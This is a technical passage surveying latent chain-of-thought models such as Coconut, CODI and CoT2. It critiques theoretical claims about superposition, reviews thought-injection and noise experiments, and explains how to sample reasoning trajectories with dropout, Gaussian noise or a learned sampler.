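The training data include a target for these probabilities at every step. In one task, the model must give each number in a list a plus or minus sign so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. For 2, 1 and 4, the best total is −2 − 1 + 4 = 1. After the first number the partial sum can be 2 or −2, and after the second it can be 3, 1, −1 or −3. CoT2 learns to produce an equal mixture of the two sums as its first thought and an equal mixture of the four as its second.

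The theory rests on an assumption with two parts. The next step must depend only on the question and the latest thought, and the model must respond to a mixture of tokens with the same mixture of its responses to the individual tokens:

$$p\Big(\cdot \,\Big|\, \sum_j \alpha_{t,j}\, e_j,\, X\Big) = \sum_j \alpha_{t,j}\; p(\cdot \mid e_j, X)$$

If this holds, each reasoning step multiplies the current probabilities by a matrix $M_t$, and the final answer distribution is $\alpha_m = \alpha_1 M_1 M_2 \cdots M_{m-1}$. The duck example is a one-step case. The routes have probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), each row of the matrix is the answer distribution for one route, and the product is (0.48, 0.34, 0.18). Gozeten and colleagues prove that a text chain sampled from the same model has this distribution on average. One deterministic pass therefore computes the answer distribution that an unlimited number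 of sampled chains would converge to, and its most probable answer is the one that a self-consistency vote over those chains would choose.

They also calculate that estimating the answer distribution to within a distance $\epsilon$ takes a number of text chains proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the error takes four times as many. In an intermediate version, the model samples $K$ tokens at every step and feeds back the average of their embeddings, which reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of $K$. The $K$ paths in a run are not independent, but the expected squared error of $N$ runs is at most $2 - 1/K$ times that of $NK$ separate text chains.

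Answer-only sampling would lose nothing if Coconut worked like this, but transformers are not linear, and the averaging can easily fail. Suppose the final hidden state for a mixture of routes is the weighted average of the hidden states for the individual routes. The output matrix then averages the routes' logits, and applying the softmax to those averages generally doesn't give the average of the routes' probabilities. In the duck example, 18 is practically impossible on route 3 and 24 on routes 1 and 2, while 20 has at least a 10% chance on every route. If "practically impossible" means one in a million, averaging the logits gives 20 a probability of 87%, although it is the most likely answer only on the route that miscounts the eggs.

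The assumption also fails at the last step of Gozeten and colleagues' own task. Before the model processes the 4, its thought is an equal mixture of 3, 1, −1 and −3. Separately, these lead to best totals of 7, 5, 3 and 1, so a model that averaged its responses to them would give each total a probability of 25%. The correct output is 1 with certainty. Gozeten and colleagues reasonably justify the assumption by noting that the paths stay separate at the intermediate steps. But to solve the task, the model must compare the four paths at the last step instead of averaging them, so its answer distribution no longer matches the one that sampled text chains would give.

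The CoT2 experiments show that trained superposition can work very well. With small two-layer models trained from scratch, CoT2 got 98.9% on the sign task, compared with 92.6% for Coconut and 84.9% for text reasoning. Another comparison sampled only CoT2's final token, since its thoughts are deterministic. The text model needed several attempts to approach CoT2's result from one.

The number of routes a thought can hold depends on its width. With embeddings of 16 numbers, models trained to track all 16 sign combinations scored 55.3%, and models trained to track eight of them scored 67.4%. With 24 numbers, the scores were 96.6% and 95.8%. A GPT-2 thought has room for many more routes, but Coconut's training never provides a target mixture, so it doesn't ensure that a thought holds the plausible routes in the right proportions.

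Text reasoning also has a theoretical advantage. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), the randomness in its decoding makes approximate counting and sampling possible.

### A proof that Coconut keeps its options open

Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, try to prove something about Coconut itself. Their lemma states that there is some constant $\delta > 0$ such that, for every latent state $h$ that the model can reach and every valid next token $u$,

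$$p(u \mid h) \le 1 - \delta$$

They conclude that Coconut's training preserves diversity in its output. If this were right, it would be a good reason to trust the spread of answers from a single trajectory.

The inequality is true because a softmax over finite logits never gives any token a probability of exactly 1. Zou and colleagues assume that the latent states stay within a closed and bounded region and that the output varies continuously over it, which guarantees that the highest probability over the region is below 1. The same reasoning applies to a text model, so the inequality isn't specific to Coconut. The reasoning also places no useful limit on how small $\delta$ can be. If one token leads its only rival by 30 logits, $\delta$ is about one in ten trillion, so the model is practically certain.

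Zou and colleagues' own proof takes another path, through the idea of an information bottleneck. They treat training as a trade-off in which a thought $h_k$ gains from carrying information about the remaining steps $S_{>k}$ and pays for carrying information about the steps it replaced, $S_{\le k}$:

$$\min \; I(h_k; S_{\le k} \mid X) - \beta(k)\, I(h_k; S_{>k} \mid X), \qquad \beta(k) \sim \frac{k}{M-k}$$

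Here $M$ is the number of steps. They argue that a model could be fully certain of the next token only if $\beta(k)$ were infinite, and that $\beta(k)$ is finite.

The most serious of several gaps in this argument is that both information terms are conditional on the question $X$, and in a Coconut model the question determines the thought. Once $X$ is known, $h_k$ can't vary, so it carries no further information. Both terms are therefore zero whatever the weights are, and the trade-off can't favour keeping options open over commitment. The proof also moves from certainty about the next token to certainty about all the remaining steps, which doesn't follow. Finally, it covers only $k < M$. A finished model that does all its reasoning in thoughts has $k = M$, where the formula makes $\beta$ infinite, and that is the case the proof needs to exclude.

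Zou and colleagues then use the lemma to derive an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Coconut's next-step distribution and a uniform one. The derivation fails when there are three or more options. A model that gives two options almost 50% each and the third almost nothing can stay under a cap on the top probability, yet its divergence from uniform grows without limit as the third probability approaches zero.

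They also measure a Symbolic Index, the probability of the most likely token at each step. For Coconut, it was between 0.2 and 0.5 on a GSM8K problem (the question about Janet's ducks) and below 0.6 on a ProsQA problem. They read this as a sign that the model is considering several paths, but each plot comes from one example.

Even with more examples, a spread-out projection would be weak evidence that a thought holds several lines of reasoning, because Coconut's training never fits the projected probabilities to any target. Suppose a thought projects to 30% for the correct category, 5% for all the other categories combined, and 65% for punctuation and unrelated words. The Symbolic Index is 0.3, which makes the thought look undecided, but the correct category has 86% of the probability assigned to categories.

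### Superposition after fine-tuning

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, looked for superposition in ordinary pretrained models, in pretrained models fine-tuned with Coconut, and in small models trained from scratch. They found signs of it only in the models trained from scratch.

The ordinary models used Soft Thinking, which feeds back weighted averages of embeddings, like CoT2, but without training. In QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the weights had an average entropy of only 0.18 nats, so most mixtures were already close to a single token. Replacing a mixture with its most probable token barely changed the hidden states. The average cosine similarity between the hidden states with and without the replacement was 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. When the probability was more spread out, it was usually split between prepositions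 or punctuation marks and not between ideas, which is a reason to distrust entropy as a count of reasoning paths.

Because those mixtures contained so little to begin with, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also fed equal mixtures of random tokens to Pythia-1B. The entropy of the projected distribution dropped sharply in the final layers of the pretrained model but stayed high in a copy with random weights. The drop developed gradually across Pythia's pretraining checkpoints, which supports their explanation that training on next-token prediction teaches a model to commit to a single token. They saw the same drop in GPT-2 after Coconut fine-tuning.

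The fine-tuned models had another way to answer without superposition. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed all the thoughts and compared the probabilities the models gave to the two possible answers to each ProsQA question.

| Fine-tuned model | Coconut accuracy | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 100.0% | 100.0% |

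Rizvi-Martel and colleagues then projected the hidden states onto the categories in each problem. In a text model, the correct next category led during the early steps and the final answer led at the end, as expected from step-by-step reasoning. In Coconut, the final answer led from the beginning. They infer that the model finds the answer in one pass over the question and then copies it through the thoughts.

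This seems to contradict the search tree that Hao and colleagues found on the same task, but the two groups used different probes. Hao and colleagues had the model write its next step, which it had been trained to do in earlier stages, while Rizvi-Martel and colleagues projected the states directly. A model that already has the answer might still spread its probability over several next steps when it has to write one. The removal test is more informative than either readout because it changes the computation and measures the effect. It shows that the model hardly needs whatever the thoughts contain on ProsQA.

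The models trained from scratch did need their thoughts. They worked on a simplified version of ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens, and their thoughts gave most weight to the correct next category while leaving a good deal for its neighbours. Without thoughts, the accuracy of a two-layer model fell from 94.5% to 13.8%, and that of a 12-layer model from 91.2% to 34.1%. (Over three training runs, the two-layer model averaged 30.9% without thoughts, so the size of the drop varies.)

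These models differ from the fine-tuned ones in more than pretraining. The from-scratch models were trained to name the $i$-th point on the path after $i$ thoughts, which directly rewards following the graph step by step. They never trained on complete written solutions in that phase. Some first learned to reason in text and still showed superposition afterwards, so learning to predict text steps doesn't rule out superposition.

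Width also mattered here. Of two models with about 15 million parameters each, the one with two layers of width 768 reached 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without. The one with twelve layers of width 320 reached 72.4% with thoughts and 70.0% without, so it made little use of its thoughts. This fits Gozeten and colleagues' finding that narrow embeddings can't hold many routes.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested fine-tuned Coconut only on logic puzzles. The shortcut they found can't fully explain performance on arithmetic, where accuracy collapsed when Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts. A consistency check that varies the trajectory should reveal very little on a fine-tuned ProsQA model, but it could reveal more on GSM8K, depending on which information in the thoughts affects the answer.

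### Injecting the thoughts from an altered question

Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) tested this directly on arithmetic in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*. They changed one number in a GSM8K question to make a twin with a different answer. In one example, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the problem is to find his age in three years. The answer is 21. In the twin, Ann is 8 and the answer is 19.

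They ran the model on the twin, saved its thoughts, and then ran it on the original question with the saved thoughts in place of its own. The question leads to 21 and the saved thoughts lead to 19, so the model's answer shows which one it followed.

They changed only numbers that appear once in the question and are used in only one step of the solution. They required every result to be a whole number and discarded twins whose new number or answer already appeared in the original solution, which left 824 pairs. For text reasoning, they injected the reference solution after recalculating it with the new number.

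A latent model can get the twin question wrong on its own, and then its thoughts for that question don't lead to the correct answer. Ouali and colleagues therefore report a separate rate for clean pairs, where the model answers both questions correctly without injection. The table also includes their own model, FLaRe, which generates its thoughts from random noise and has a second training stage on its own successful thoughts.

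| Model | Twin's answer, clean pairs | Twin's answer, all pairs | Neither answer, all pairs | Original answer, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 19.2% | 7.3% | 63.2% | 29.5% |
| PCCoT | 62.3% | 27.7% | 51.6% | 20.8% |
| CODI | 68.4% | 31.8% | 48.4% | 19.8% |
| FLaRe, stage 2 | 76.1% | 37.3% | 47.7% | 15.0% |
| FLaRe, stage 1 | 91.4% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 8.7% |
| Text reasoning | 99.9% | 97.2% | 2.5% | 0.2% |

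The rates over all pairs make the latent models look worse than they are, because text reasoning always received correct steps, so the clean pairs are a fairer comparison. On those pairs, CODI's answers followed the injected thoughts about two thirds of the time, so its thoughts often carry the result that the answer depends on. Coconut's answers followed them less than one fifth of the time, even though the same thoughts had led to the right answer on the twin. Coconut evidently gets much of what it needs from the question, which it can still attend to while generating the answer.

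This is different from ignoring the thoughts, because Coconut kept the original answer on only 29.5% of all pairs and gave neither answer on 63.2%. Some of the "neither" cases must be problems that Coconut gets wrong anyway, since it solves only 36% of GSM8K, but Ouali and colleagues don't separate these out. They do for FLaRe, which also got the twin wrong in at least 96% of its "neither" cases. The rest of Coconut's could be cases where the question and the thoughts conflicted and the model combined them into a third number.

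Ouali and colleagues also checked whether the thoughts were readable when the changed number affects an intermediate result. Coconut's injected thoughts, projected onto the vocabulary, showed the twin's values in 44.7% of these pairs, but Coconut gave the twin's answer in only 8.9%. For CODI, the values were readable in 24.8% of pairs, and the model gave the twin's answer in 40.3%. So a value can appear in the projection without affecting the answer, or affect the answer without appearing in the projection. If that is true of one intermediate result, then seeing two candidate results in a projection is weak evidence that the model is following two lines of reasoning.

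### Replacing the thoughts with noise

Wang, Vu and colleagues took a cruder approach with a GPT-2 Coconut model. They blended each thought with Gaussian noise,

$$\tilde{s}_i = r \cdot \text{noise} + (1-r)\, s_i$$

and raised $r$ from 0, which leaves the thought intact, to 1, which leaves only noise. They took five samples per GSM8K question and measured coverage, the number of correct answers, and how often the most common answer stayed the same as at the previous noise level.

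| Share of noise | Coverage at 5 | Correct answers out of 5 | Distinct answers | Most common answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.20% | 1.55 | 1.86 | – |
| 0.2 | 38.67% | 1.50 | 1.92 | 76.35% |
| 0.4 | 34.80% | 1.24 | 2.22 | 67.32% |
| 0.6 | 20.32% | 0.55 | 2.56 | 44.73% |
| 0.8 | 15.62% | 0.37 | 2.62 | 49.43% |
| 1.0 | 12.59% | 0.32 | 2.49 | 53.83% |

Pure noise reduced coverage by about two thirds, to 12.59%. Wang and colleagues take the remaining coverage as evidence that the model can answer many problems without its thoughts. That reading is generous, since coverage is a lenient measure. On average, only 0.32 of five samples were correct, or about 6%, while Hao and colleagues' GPT-2 trained without any reasoning got 16.5%. Besides removing the thoughts, noise gives the model six inputs unlike anything in its training, which can spoil an answer it might otherwise have reached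 from the question.

At a noise share of 0.2, coverage fell by only half a point, but the most common answer changed on almost a quarter of the questions. Some of those answers would probably have changed between two sets of five samples without extra noise, but Wang and colleagues don't report that baseline. Even so, answers can clearly change while coverage stays stable, and a consistency check depends on the answers.

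The noise test measures whether Coconut needs working thoughts at all, while the twin test measures whether the answer in those thoughts overrides the question. Coconut performs much worse when noise destroys its thoughts, but it rarely follows thoughts taken from another question. Both results could occur if the model needs its thoughts for part of the calculation but still takes numbers from the question when it writes the answer. It would then fail on noise, and with a twin's thoughts it would often give neither question's answer.

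FLaRe's accuracy depended heavily on what replaced its thoughts. Its first-stage version was 55.3% accurate with its own thoughts, 47.4% with an average thought, 40.6% with none, and 5.9% with thoughts from an unrelated question. Because misleading thoughts lowered accuracy far more than missing ones, a large drop under noise doesn't measure how much useful information the original thoughts contained.

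The twin test also appears to have used a different model from Wang and colleagues, who used GPT-2. Judging by its accuracy, the Coconut model in the twin test was the 1-billion-parameter Llama version. In Cui and colleagues' noise experiment, GPT-2 depended on its thoughts much more than the Llama version did, so a GPT-2 Coconut might follow a twin's thoughts more than 7.3% of the time. Nobody seems to have run that test.

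Neither experiment shows that an arithmetic thought holds several lines of reasoning. They do show that changing the thoughts can change the answer, so sampling different trajectories could produce different answers. They also show why those answers need careful interpretation, since a new answer might come from a different line of reasoning or from thoughts that no longer fit the question.

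## Varying the trajectory with dropout or Gaussian noise

A user can get several trajectories, and possibly different answers, for one question by disturbing the thoughts differently on each run. The two common ways are to switch off random parts of the network while it computes the thoughts (dropout) and to add random numbers to the thoughts (Gaussian noise). Neither requires retraining, but the results depend heavily on how large a disturbance the user chooses.

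### Dropout during the latent steps

Dropout was designed for training. It sets a random share of the network's units to zero so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them, and it is normally off once training ends. To sample trajectories, the user turns it back on for part of the run:

1. The model reads the question with dropout off. All runs share the saved result.
2. For run $n$, the software draws a random mask $m^{(n)}$ of zeros and ones, in which each entry is zero with probability $p$.
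3. The model computes its six thoughts with the mask applied. A unit with value $u_j$ becomes $m_j u_j/(1-p)$, where the division keeps its average value unchanged.
4. The software turns dropout off and adds the end marker, and the full network generates the answer.
5. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has $N$ answers.

If $\theta^{(n)}$ stands for the network with mask $n$ applied, the loop from the first section becomes

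$$s_i^{(n)} = f_{\theta^{(n)}}\big(X, s_{<i}^{(n)}\big)$$

Dropout must be on when the model processes the start marker, because the model's output at that position is the first thought. Otherwise, all the trajectories begin with the same vector.

Implementations differ in how long they keep a dropout mask and where they apply dropout. The pseudocode of You and colleagues draws a new mask for every thought, while Jung keeps one mask for the whole trajectory and stores the random seed to reproduce the trajectory exactly later. You and colleagues apply dropout after the feed-forward layer in each block. Jung warns that many modern models offer only a few places to apply dropout and were often pretrained without it.

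### Adding Gaussian noise to each thought

Here the network stays intact and the software changes what it feeds back:

1. The model reads the question and computes a thought $s_i$.
2. The software draws a separate random number for each coordinate of the thought, from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. It adds these numbers to the thought and feeds the sum back as the next input.
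4. After six thoughts, the model generates the answer without further noise.

$$\tilde{s}_i = s_i + \epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_{i+1} = f_\theta(X, \tilde{s}_{\le i})$$

*GTS* adds no noise to the output at the sixth latent position. Noise there would have no effect, because the next input is the end marker and the model never feeds that output back. CODI passes each thought through a small extra module that ends in a normalisation layer, and *GTS* adds the noise after that layer so that the normalisation can't weaken it.

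Either method takes much less time than sampling text. You et al. measured 1.32 seconds per question to sample 32 Coconut trajectories on one H100 GPU, and 9.80 seconds to sample 32 text chains.

### Why the answers are usually greedy

If the user varies the trajectory and also samples the answer tokens, either can make two runs disagree. With greedy decoding, any difference must come from the trajectory, so *GTS* decodes greedily.

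The drawback is that greedy decoding keeps only the top answer from each trajectory's answer distribution. On the duck problem, one trajectory might give 18 a probability of 55% and another 95%, and both would return 18. Yet a shift from 51% to 49% can change the answer. Saving the answer probabilities as well would show how much the trajectories differ.

### What the spread is supposed to represent

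You and colleagues read the spread under dropout as uncertainty about the weights. In their derivation, the training data $D$ leave many sets of weights $\omega$ plausible, and a prediction should average over them:

$$p(a \mid x, D) = \int p(a \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega$$

Nobody can compute $p(\omega \mid D)$ for a language model, so masked copies of one trained network take its place.

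The main weakness is that the dropout rate does not come from the data. Dropout at rate $p$ gives a unit's value a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ times its size, which is 33% at a rate of 0.1 and 100% at 0.5. More training data would normally narrow the range of plausible weights, but a rate of 0.1 switches off a tenth of the units however much data there is. The answers would become more stable only if the extra data made the network less sensitive to missing units.

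Redrawing the mask at every step further weakens the Bayesian interpretation, because each of the six thoughts then comes from a different network and no single set of weights would have produced the trajectory. Jung's version avoids this problem. The Bayesian argument also assumes that the model was trained with dropout, so that its weights were fitted to work under random masks, which is doubtful for many recent models.

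They relate Gaussian noise to randomness in the input, and approximate its effect on an output $f$ as

$$\text{Var}[f(s+\epsilon)] \approx \sigma^2 J J^\top$$

where the matrix $J$ contains the rate at which each output changes with each coordinate of the thought. The model determines $J$ and the user determines $\sigma^2$, so doubling $\sigma$ quadruples the variance on any question. It is also a stretch to call this input noise. A misprinted number in the lawn question would be noise in the input, but a random vector added to the third thought doesn't correspond to anything in the question.

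The spread of answers from either method therefore has no absolute meaning, but it can still help rank questions. If the answers to one question vary more than the answers to another at the same setting, the calculation for the first question is more fragile.

### Dropout on GPT-2 Coconut

Wang and colleagues ran their reproduction of GPT-2 Coconut on the GSM8K test questions with dropout on, at the same rate as in training.

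| Trajectories per question | Coverage | Distinct answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.08% | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 35.10% | 1.33 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 38.67% | 1.72 | 1.24 |
| 8 | 41.02% | 2.16 | 2.45 |
| 16 | 42.61% | 2.62 | 4.95 |
| 32 | 44.43% | 3.17 | 9.84 |

Dropout made a single run slightly less accurate than the ordinary deterministic run. Coverage passed 35% with two runs, and with 32 runs it was more than 13 points above its starting value. Voting and reward models recovered only a small part of this gain.

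The number of distinct answers grew slowly, by between 0.33 and 0.55 each time the number of runs doubled, so on most questions the same few answers evidently recur. About 56% of questions had no correct answer in 32 runs, and the rest averaged 22 correct runs. Much of the coverage therefore comes from questions that the model solves on most runs, and dropout helps on a smaller group that the model solves only sometimes.

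Answer-only sampling produced far more variety in Cui and colleagues' experiment, where the improved GPT-2 Coconut gave 15.8 different answers in 100 samples from one trajectory. If Wang and colleagues' dropout curve continued at the same pace, 100 trajectories would give a little over four. Varying the trajectory therefore won't necessarily reveal more disagreement than answer-only sampling. This comparison doesn't show that the trajectory matters less than the answer stage, because the two models differ and the number of different answers depends on the sampling temperature.

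### Comparing the two methods on three models

You et al. compared dropout and noise in a paper first posted in October 2025 and later revised. They used GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI, plus CoLaR on Llama 3.2 1B. CoLaR determines when to stop, up to a limit of 64 thoughts. The benchmarks were GSM8K, GSM-Hard (similar problems with larger numbers) and MultiArith (600 multi-step arithmetic problems). For each method, they used the setting with the highest coverage at 64 samples.

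Coverage rose with the number of samples and then began to level off. Coverage can't fall as samples are added, because an extra sample can't undo an earlier success, so the differences between the curves are more informative than the rise itself. Dropout had higher coverage than noise at almost every number of samples. CODI was clearly better than Coconut with one sample, but the two were nearly equal with 64. Coconut could apparently produce the correct answer to many questions that its deterministic run got wrong.

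In a separate comparison with four samples, GPT-2 Coconut's coverage rose from 34.0% to 46.7% on GSM8K and from 7.0% to 9.5% on GSM-Hard. Text reasoning on the same backbone reached 50.7% coverage on GSM8K with four samples. You et al. point out that Coconut's 46.7% beats text reasoning's 42.9% accuracy with less computation, but this compares four Coconut attempts with one text attempt.

Four samples gave higher coverage here than 32 did for Wang and colleagues, with the same kind of model on the same benchmark. You and colleagues started from a slightly more accurate model and tuned the disturbance, while Wang and colleagues kept the rate used in training. The pseudocode doesn't specify whether You and colleagues decoded the answers greedily. If they sampled the answers instead, some of the coverage came from that sampling.

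Ouali and colleagues found much smaller gains. They added noise to the thoughts and took 16 samples per GSM8K question. Coverage exceeded greedy accuracy by 4.6 points for Coconut, 3.5 for CODI and 0.8 for PCCoT, and voting did not improve on the greedy answer for any of them. Their models appear to be the 1-billion-parameter Llama versions. Llama Coconut depends less on its thoughts than GPT-2 Coconut does, so adding noise to them would affect its answers less. A poorly chosen noise scale could also explain the small gains.

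### How much diversity helps

To measure how different the trajectories were, You and colleagues compared the thoughts at each step. For $N$ trajectories on a question $x$, the diversity at step $t$ is

$$d_t(x) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_t^{(i)}, h_t^{(j)}\big)\Big)$$

where $h_t^{(i)}$ is the $t$-th thought of trajectory $i$. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The overall diversity score is the average of $d_t(x)$ over all steps and questions.

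This score measures diversity among the thoughts, not the answers, and the user partly determines it by choosing how much noise to add. Suppose the noise vector is as long as the thought it is added to. Random vectors with hundreds of coordinates are nearly always close to perpendicular, so two noisy copies of the same first thought have a cosine of about 0.5. Their diversity is therefore also about 0.5 before the model processes either copy.

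With both methods, coverage was highest at moderate diversity. With too little disturbance, the model kept producing the same trajectory, and too much ruined the calculation. At high diversity, coverage with noise mostly held steady or even improved, while coverage with dropout fell sharply. One plausible reason is that strong dropout damages the network that computes every later thought, whereas noise leaves it intact.

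You et al. conclude that dropout is better for hard questions and noise is more robust when the disturbance is large. They explain this with two-dimensional maps of the sampled thoughts for one easy and one hard question. Dropout moved the thoughts in particular directions, while noise scattered them evenly around the undisturbed thought. On the easy question, correct trajectories lay near the centre, so strong dropout moved the thoughts away from them. On the hard question, correct trajectories lay further out, where dropout was more likely to reach them.

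The maps are weak support for a general rule because they cover only two questions, and the projection method, t-SNE, doesn't preserve distances or densities. In the full space, the noisy thoughts lie on a thin shell around the original rather than concentrating near it, because with 768 coordinates and $\sigma = 0.5$, almost every noise vector has a length close to $0.5\sqrt{768} \approx 14$. The coverage curves are better evidence that tuned dropout finds more correct answers. The explanation in terms of easy and hard questions is still a hypothesis.

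### Recommended settings and why they don't transfer

For GPT-2 models, You and colleagues suggest a dropout rate of 0.1 to 0.3 or a noise scale of 0.5 to 0.7. For 1-billion-parameter Llama models, they suggest 0.01 to 0.03 for both. The methods brought small gains on Render-of-Thought, which trains latent reasoning using written steps rendered as images. Coverage also rose on the much harder benchmarks GPQA and AIME, but these small models still solved few of the problems.

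The two sets of ranges differ widely, and model size alone doesn't explain the gap. *GTS* used $\sigma = 1$ on a 1-billion-parameter Llama version of CODI, more than 30 times the top of the suggested range, and coverage still rose with more samples. It also used dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.5 on the same model, and the answer distribution barely changed. Much of the gap is probably due to where the noise or dropout is applied. Noise added after a normalisation layer acts on vectors of a different size, and dropout in a few attention layers is much milder than dropout after every feed-forward layer.

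The effect of a given $\sigma$ depends on the magnitude of the thoughts, which can differ even between models with the same backbone. Duraipandian, Boyane et al. (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, added noise to the input embeddings of GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI. The same $\sigma$ disturbed Coconut relatively more because its hidden states are smaller. You et al. saw a similar effect within a single trajectory, where a fixed $\sigma$ made diversity fluctuate from one thought to the next because the thoughts differ in magnitude. Dropout kept diversity fairly even.

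A better way to set the noise is therefore as a fraction $\rho$ of the thought's own length. For a thought with $d$ coordinates,

$$\sigma_i = \rho\, \frac{\lVert s_i \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, the noise vector is about a fifth as long as the thought vector at every step and in every model. Using the same $\rho$ doesn't guarantee equal effects on the answer, but it makes steps and models easier to compare than using the same $\sigma$.

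The best setting also depends on the number of samples. A strong disturbance lowers the accuracy of each run, which matters a lot with two samples and less with 64. In *GTS*, unit noise slightly reduced coverage at two samples, and dropout of 0.5 sharply reduced Coconut's coverage when there were few samples. Wang and colleagues' noise test points the same way. Blending in 40% noise is roughly like adding noise with $\sigma = 0.67$ to an intact thought, if their noise had unit variance. This lies inside the suggested GPT-2 range, yet it cut coverage at five samples by 4.4 points. (Those runs apparently had dropout on as well, since they gave 1.86 distinct answers even without noise.)

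### Choosing a setting on held-out questions

The user needs a few hundred questions with known answers that won't appear in the final check, and then:

1. runs the model once per question without any disturbance, as a baseline;
2. tries a range of settings, such as $\rho$ or $p$ at 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, with as many trajectories as the final check will use;
3. decodes greedily and records the accuracy of a single run, the coverage, the number of distinct answers and how often the answer differs from the baseline;
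4. fixes the setting, and reports it along with the place where the disturbance enters and whether the mask changes between thoughts.

What counts as the best setting depends on the purpose. Coverage is the obvious measure for someone who has a reliable way to pick out the correct answer. For estimating uncertainty, *GTS* makes the point that good uncertainty estimates and a good search for correct answers are different aims. A more suitable measure in that case is the average log-probability of the correct answer $a^*$ after pooling the trajectories $z^{(n)}$:

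$$\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p\big(a^* \mid x, z^{(n)}\big)\right)$$

This score is high when the trajectories agree on correct answers but still give the correct answer some probability where the model would otherwise be confidently wrong. If the score is highest without dropout or noise, the added spread provides no useful information about the model's errors.

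*GTS* gives some reference points for too little and too much disturbance. For each GSM8K question, it took the best of 32 trajectories and measured how far the log-odds of the correct answer's first token rose above the undisturbed run. It counted a rise of more than 0.5, which multiplies the odds by more than about 1.65, as a clear gain. The last column gives the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the undisturbed answer distribution.

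| Model | Disturbance | Average best gain in log-odds | Questions with a clear gain | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | Dropout 0.1 | 1.09 | 61% | 0.05 |
| Coconut, GPT-2 | Dropout 0.5 | −0.87 | 40% | 0.28 |
| Coconut, GPT-2 | Noise, σ = 1 | 0.34 | 51% | 0.20 |
| CODI, Llama 1B | Dropout 0.1 | 0.53 | 31% | 0.01 |
| CODI, Llama 1B | Dropout 0.5 | 0.47 | 39% | 0.06 |
| CODI, Llama 1B | Noise, σ = 1 | 0.11 | 38% | 0.15 |

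Dropout of 0.5 was clearly too high for Coconut. On a typical question, even in the best of 32 trajectories, the odds of the correct answer were only about 0.4 times those in the undisturbed run. For CODI, dropout of 0.1 was probably too low, since it hardly changed the answer distribution, and raising it to 0.5 increased the share of questions with a clear gain.

If these probabilities are unavailable, the most useful sign of too much disturbance is single-run accuracy well below the baseline. Another sign is that the number of distinct answers grows while coverage stays flat or falls, because the new answers are then mostly wrong. With too little disturbance, nearly every run repeats the baseline answer and coverage stays close to baseline accuracy.

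Repeated answers can also mean that the model doesn't use its thoughts, as with the fine-tuned Coconut models on ProsQA. The user can test for this by raising the dropout rate or noise scale far above any sensible setting. If accuracy collapses, the thoughts affect the answers, and the original setting may have been too weak. If the answers still don't change, no dropout rate or noise scale will make the check informative.

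## Models that learn a distribution over latent thoughts

A noise scale tuned on held-out questions is a single number. It applies equally to easy and hard questions, and to every coordinate of every thought. Several newer methods let training determine the randomness instead. Some train a small network to decide how to disturb each thought. Others have no fixed thought to disturb, and train the model to turn each draw of random numbers into a thought of its own. With $\epsilon$ for standard normal noise and $x$ for the question, the options are

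$$\begin{aligned}
\text{fixed noise:}\quad & \tilde{s}_i = s_i + \sigma\,\epsilon_i \\
\text{learned disturbance:}\quad & \tilde{s}_i = s_i + \mu_\phi(s_i) + \sigma_\phi(s_i) \odot \epsilon_i \\
\text{learned distribution:}\quad & z = G_\theta(x, \epsilon)
\end{aligned}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. *GTS* argues that dropout and fixed noise do not define an explicit distribution over thoughts. For Gaussian noise this is too strong, since the noisy thoughts follow a normal distribution centred on $s_i$ with variance $\sigma^2$. What fixed noise lacks is a reason for that distribution rather than another. Training supplies a reason, but then the spread means only what the training objective rewarded.

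### The Gaussian Thought Sampler

The Gaussian Thought Sampler, which *GTS* introduced in February 2026, adds a learned disturbance to an existing Coconut or CODI model:

1. The original model stays frozen and computes a thought $h_k$ as usual.
2. Two small networks read $h_k$. One outputs a mean $\mu_k$ and the other the logarithm of a standard deviation $\sigma_k$, with a separate value for each coordinate.
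3. The software draws the noise $\epsilon_k$ and computes the disturbance $z_k = \mu_k + \sigma_k \odot \epsilon_k$.
4. It feeds $h_k + z_k$ back as the next input, and the frozen model computes the next thought from there.
5. After the last thought, the model decodes its answer greedily.

The two networks add less than 2% to the model's parameters.

The sampler's mean shifts all samples of a thought in the same direction, so the sampler can correct the model as well as vary its thoughts. For Coconut, the shift was typically 0.3 to 0.5 times as large as the noise. For CODI, it was strongest at the second thought. *GTS* compares the whole sampler with dropout and fixed noise, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the shift and how much from better-shaped noise. Testing the shift without noise would help separate the two.

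Training needs questions with known answers. For each question, the model produces 32 trajectories and answers, and trajectory $n$ earns the reward

$$r^{(n)} = \pm 1 + 0.2\, c^{(n)}$$

with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The confidence term $c^{(n)}$ lies between −1 and 1. It depends on the average log-probability per token of the answer, compared with the other correct answers to the question if the answer is correct, and with the other wrong answers if it is wrong. Confidence raises the reward of a correct answer and lowers that of a wrong one. Correct answers therefore earn between 0.8 and 1.2 and wrong ones between −1.2 and −0.8, so confidence never outweighs correctness.

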